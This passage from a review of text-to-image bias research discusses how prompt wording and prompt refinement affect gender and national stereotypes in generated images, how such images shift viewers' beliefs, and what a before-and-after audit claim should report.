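Users can also try to avoid stereotypes by wording their prompts carefully. In *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2025) tested this with MAGBIG, their benchmark for gender stereotypes only. They generated more than 1.8 million images with five generators and prompts in nine languages. Some prompts named an occupation, such as "accountant", while others described it, as in "a person who manages finances for others as a profession". Describing the occupation avoids the masculine job titles that languages such as German and Spanish use by default.

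Friedrich and colleagues found that the descriptions reduced gender bias on average but left it far above what chance would produce, and the effect varied by generator and language. With the descriptions, however, the generators needed roughly 10% more attempts to produce 100 images with a visible face, and the images more often showed someone at work against a detailed background.

By changing the framing, the new wording could raise competence ratings without changing how the generator draws people from that country. Someone may look more capable at a desk full of documents than in a plain portrait. Ratings of close crops of the faces would show whether this had happened.

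Explicit wording worked much better in MAGBIG than in IMPLICIT-Bench, where many requests failed. When a MAGBIG prompt used a feminine form, almost all the images showed women. The results may differ because IMPLICIT-Bench uses scenes deliberately selected for their stereotyped defaults and covers many traits that are harder to draw than gender.

*Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* deals more directly with nationality. Of its 100 prompts, 34 had the form "a photo of a Bangladeshi person". The researchers calculated the Social Stereotype Index for the images from these prompts using OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answered 12 yes-or-no questions about negative stereotypes on topics such as clothing, food and socioeconomic status. GPT-4o then refined the prompts to reduce stereotypes, and the researchers generated new images with DALL-E 3, Midjourney and a generator from Stability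 AI.

For the nationality prompts, the average index fell from 0.36 to 0.14, or from about 4.3 stereotypes out of 12 to 1.7. GPT-4o both refined the prompts and scored the images, so some of the drop may come from using the same model's criteria for both. Two of the researchers checked its answers for 90 sets of images and agreed with about 88%, so the scoring method is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

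A larger problem is that the refined prompts described something different. The one for Bangladesh specified "a confident Bangladeshi person standing in an urban environment, dressed smartly". "Confident" is one of the five competence items in the original SCM scale, so raters would probably score these images higher on competence because the prompt specified confidence. To find out whether the gap between nationalities has changed, the auditor would have to use the same description for every nationality.

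The refined images also lost detail that might have been accurate. They tended to show cities, offices and groups of people instead of anything specific to the country. In the images of occupations, the setting often changed but the main person didn't. For example, the dietitian was still always a woman, but now in a more public place.

The researchers interviewed 17 people in the United States and found that many wanted more diversity but still expected familiar images. One participant imagined a French person among narrow streets and balconies, perhaps with the Eiffel Tower in the background. In 153 comparisons, participants preferred the refined images 47% of the time and the originals 43%, and were undecided in the rest. The sample is too small to show that either version is more popular. Participants also sometimes preferred images that matched the request less well, so an audit can't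 use preference to measure fidelity to the request.

### What viewers believe and choose

Even a mitigation that clearly changes the images may not change what viewers think of the people in them. AlDahoul and colleagues tested the effect on viewers in four experiments with US participants. In one, people saw six images of Middle Eastern men, described each man's age, skin tone and facial hair, and then estimated what percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards. Some saw images from SDXL in which every man had a beard, while others saw more varied images from SDXL-Div. Another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any images.

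The uniform images raised the estimates and the varied ones lowered them, compared with the group that saw no images. Experiments on headcoverings among Middle Eastern women and on the share of men in certain professions had the same result. In the fourth experiment, on the share of White people in professions, the varied images lowered the estimates but the SDXL images had no significant effect. Telling participants that the images came from AI rather than an artist made no measurable difference.

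These effects may be short-lived. Participants answered right after seeing the images, and those in the beard experiment had just described six men's facial hair. The study also treats a lower estimate as less biased without comparing it with the real share of men who have beards. Participants estimated percentages, and the experiments did not measure warmth or competence.

*Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* examined which images people choose to use. The researchers collected 1,110 images from ChatGPT, Midjourney and the design platform Canva, and ran five preregistered experiments with 2,994 US adults. The more stereotyped images participants had to choose from, the more likely they were to pick one. Making participants aware of the stereotypes led some to avoid those they considered harmful, but did not reduce how often participants picked those they considered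 harmless.

Users may see no reason to avoid complimentary national stereotypes, such as the punctual German. A warning label might therefore do little about them, while a generator that offered more varied images could change what people select. However, the study covers stereotypes about sex and race, and its published summary reports choices and beliefs but doesn't mention warmth or competence ratings.

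It is still unknown whether a mitigation changes how people judge a nationality. An auditor could randomly assign viewers to see images generated before the mitigation, images generated after it, or no images, then have them rate the nationality itself on the items of the stereotype content model (SCM). Asking viewers whether they would help or avoid people from that country would also test the BIAS map's predictions about behaviour.

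### What a before-and-after claim must report

A claim that a mitigation reduced national stereotypes should come with enough detail for someone else to check it:

- **The change itself.** The auditor should name the generator's version and the dates of both sets of images, and publish the revised prompts if the developer discloses them. A commercial system may have changed in other ways between the two dates.
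- **Prompts that the developer didn't use to build the mitigation.** AlDahoul and colleagues, for instance, kept 11 of their 32 professions out of the retraining and used them to test whether the effect carried over.
- **All four results, by nationality.** For portrayal, this means both averages for each nationality, the change in the gap and its interval. A gap can close because one group looks better or because the other looks worse.
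- **Missing images.** Urman and colleagues found that DALL-E 3 blocked 72% of prompts about politics in mainland China but fewer than 17% for English-speaking countries. If a mitigation makes refusals more common, the remaining images may look better only because the generator no longer draws the difficult cases.
- **The raters or judge.** The report should say which countries the raters came from and whether they knew which images were new. An AI judge should be a different model from the one that rewrote the prompts, and the auditor should check it against people on both sets of images.
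- **The benchmark.** Any claim about exaggeration needs one, whether reported stereotypes, population data or an equal split.

For the invented audit, a suitable claim would be that the competence gap between images of Germans and Ethiopians shrank by 0.6 points in Brazilian raters' scores (95% interval 0.23 to 0.97). If the share of images matching the prompt had also fallen from 95% to 80%, that drop would belong in the same sentence.
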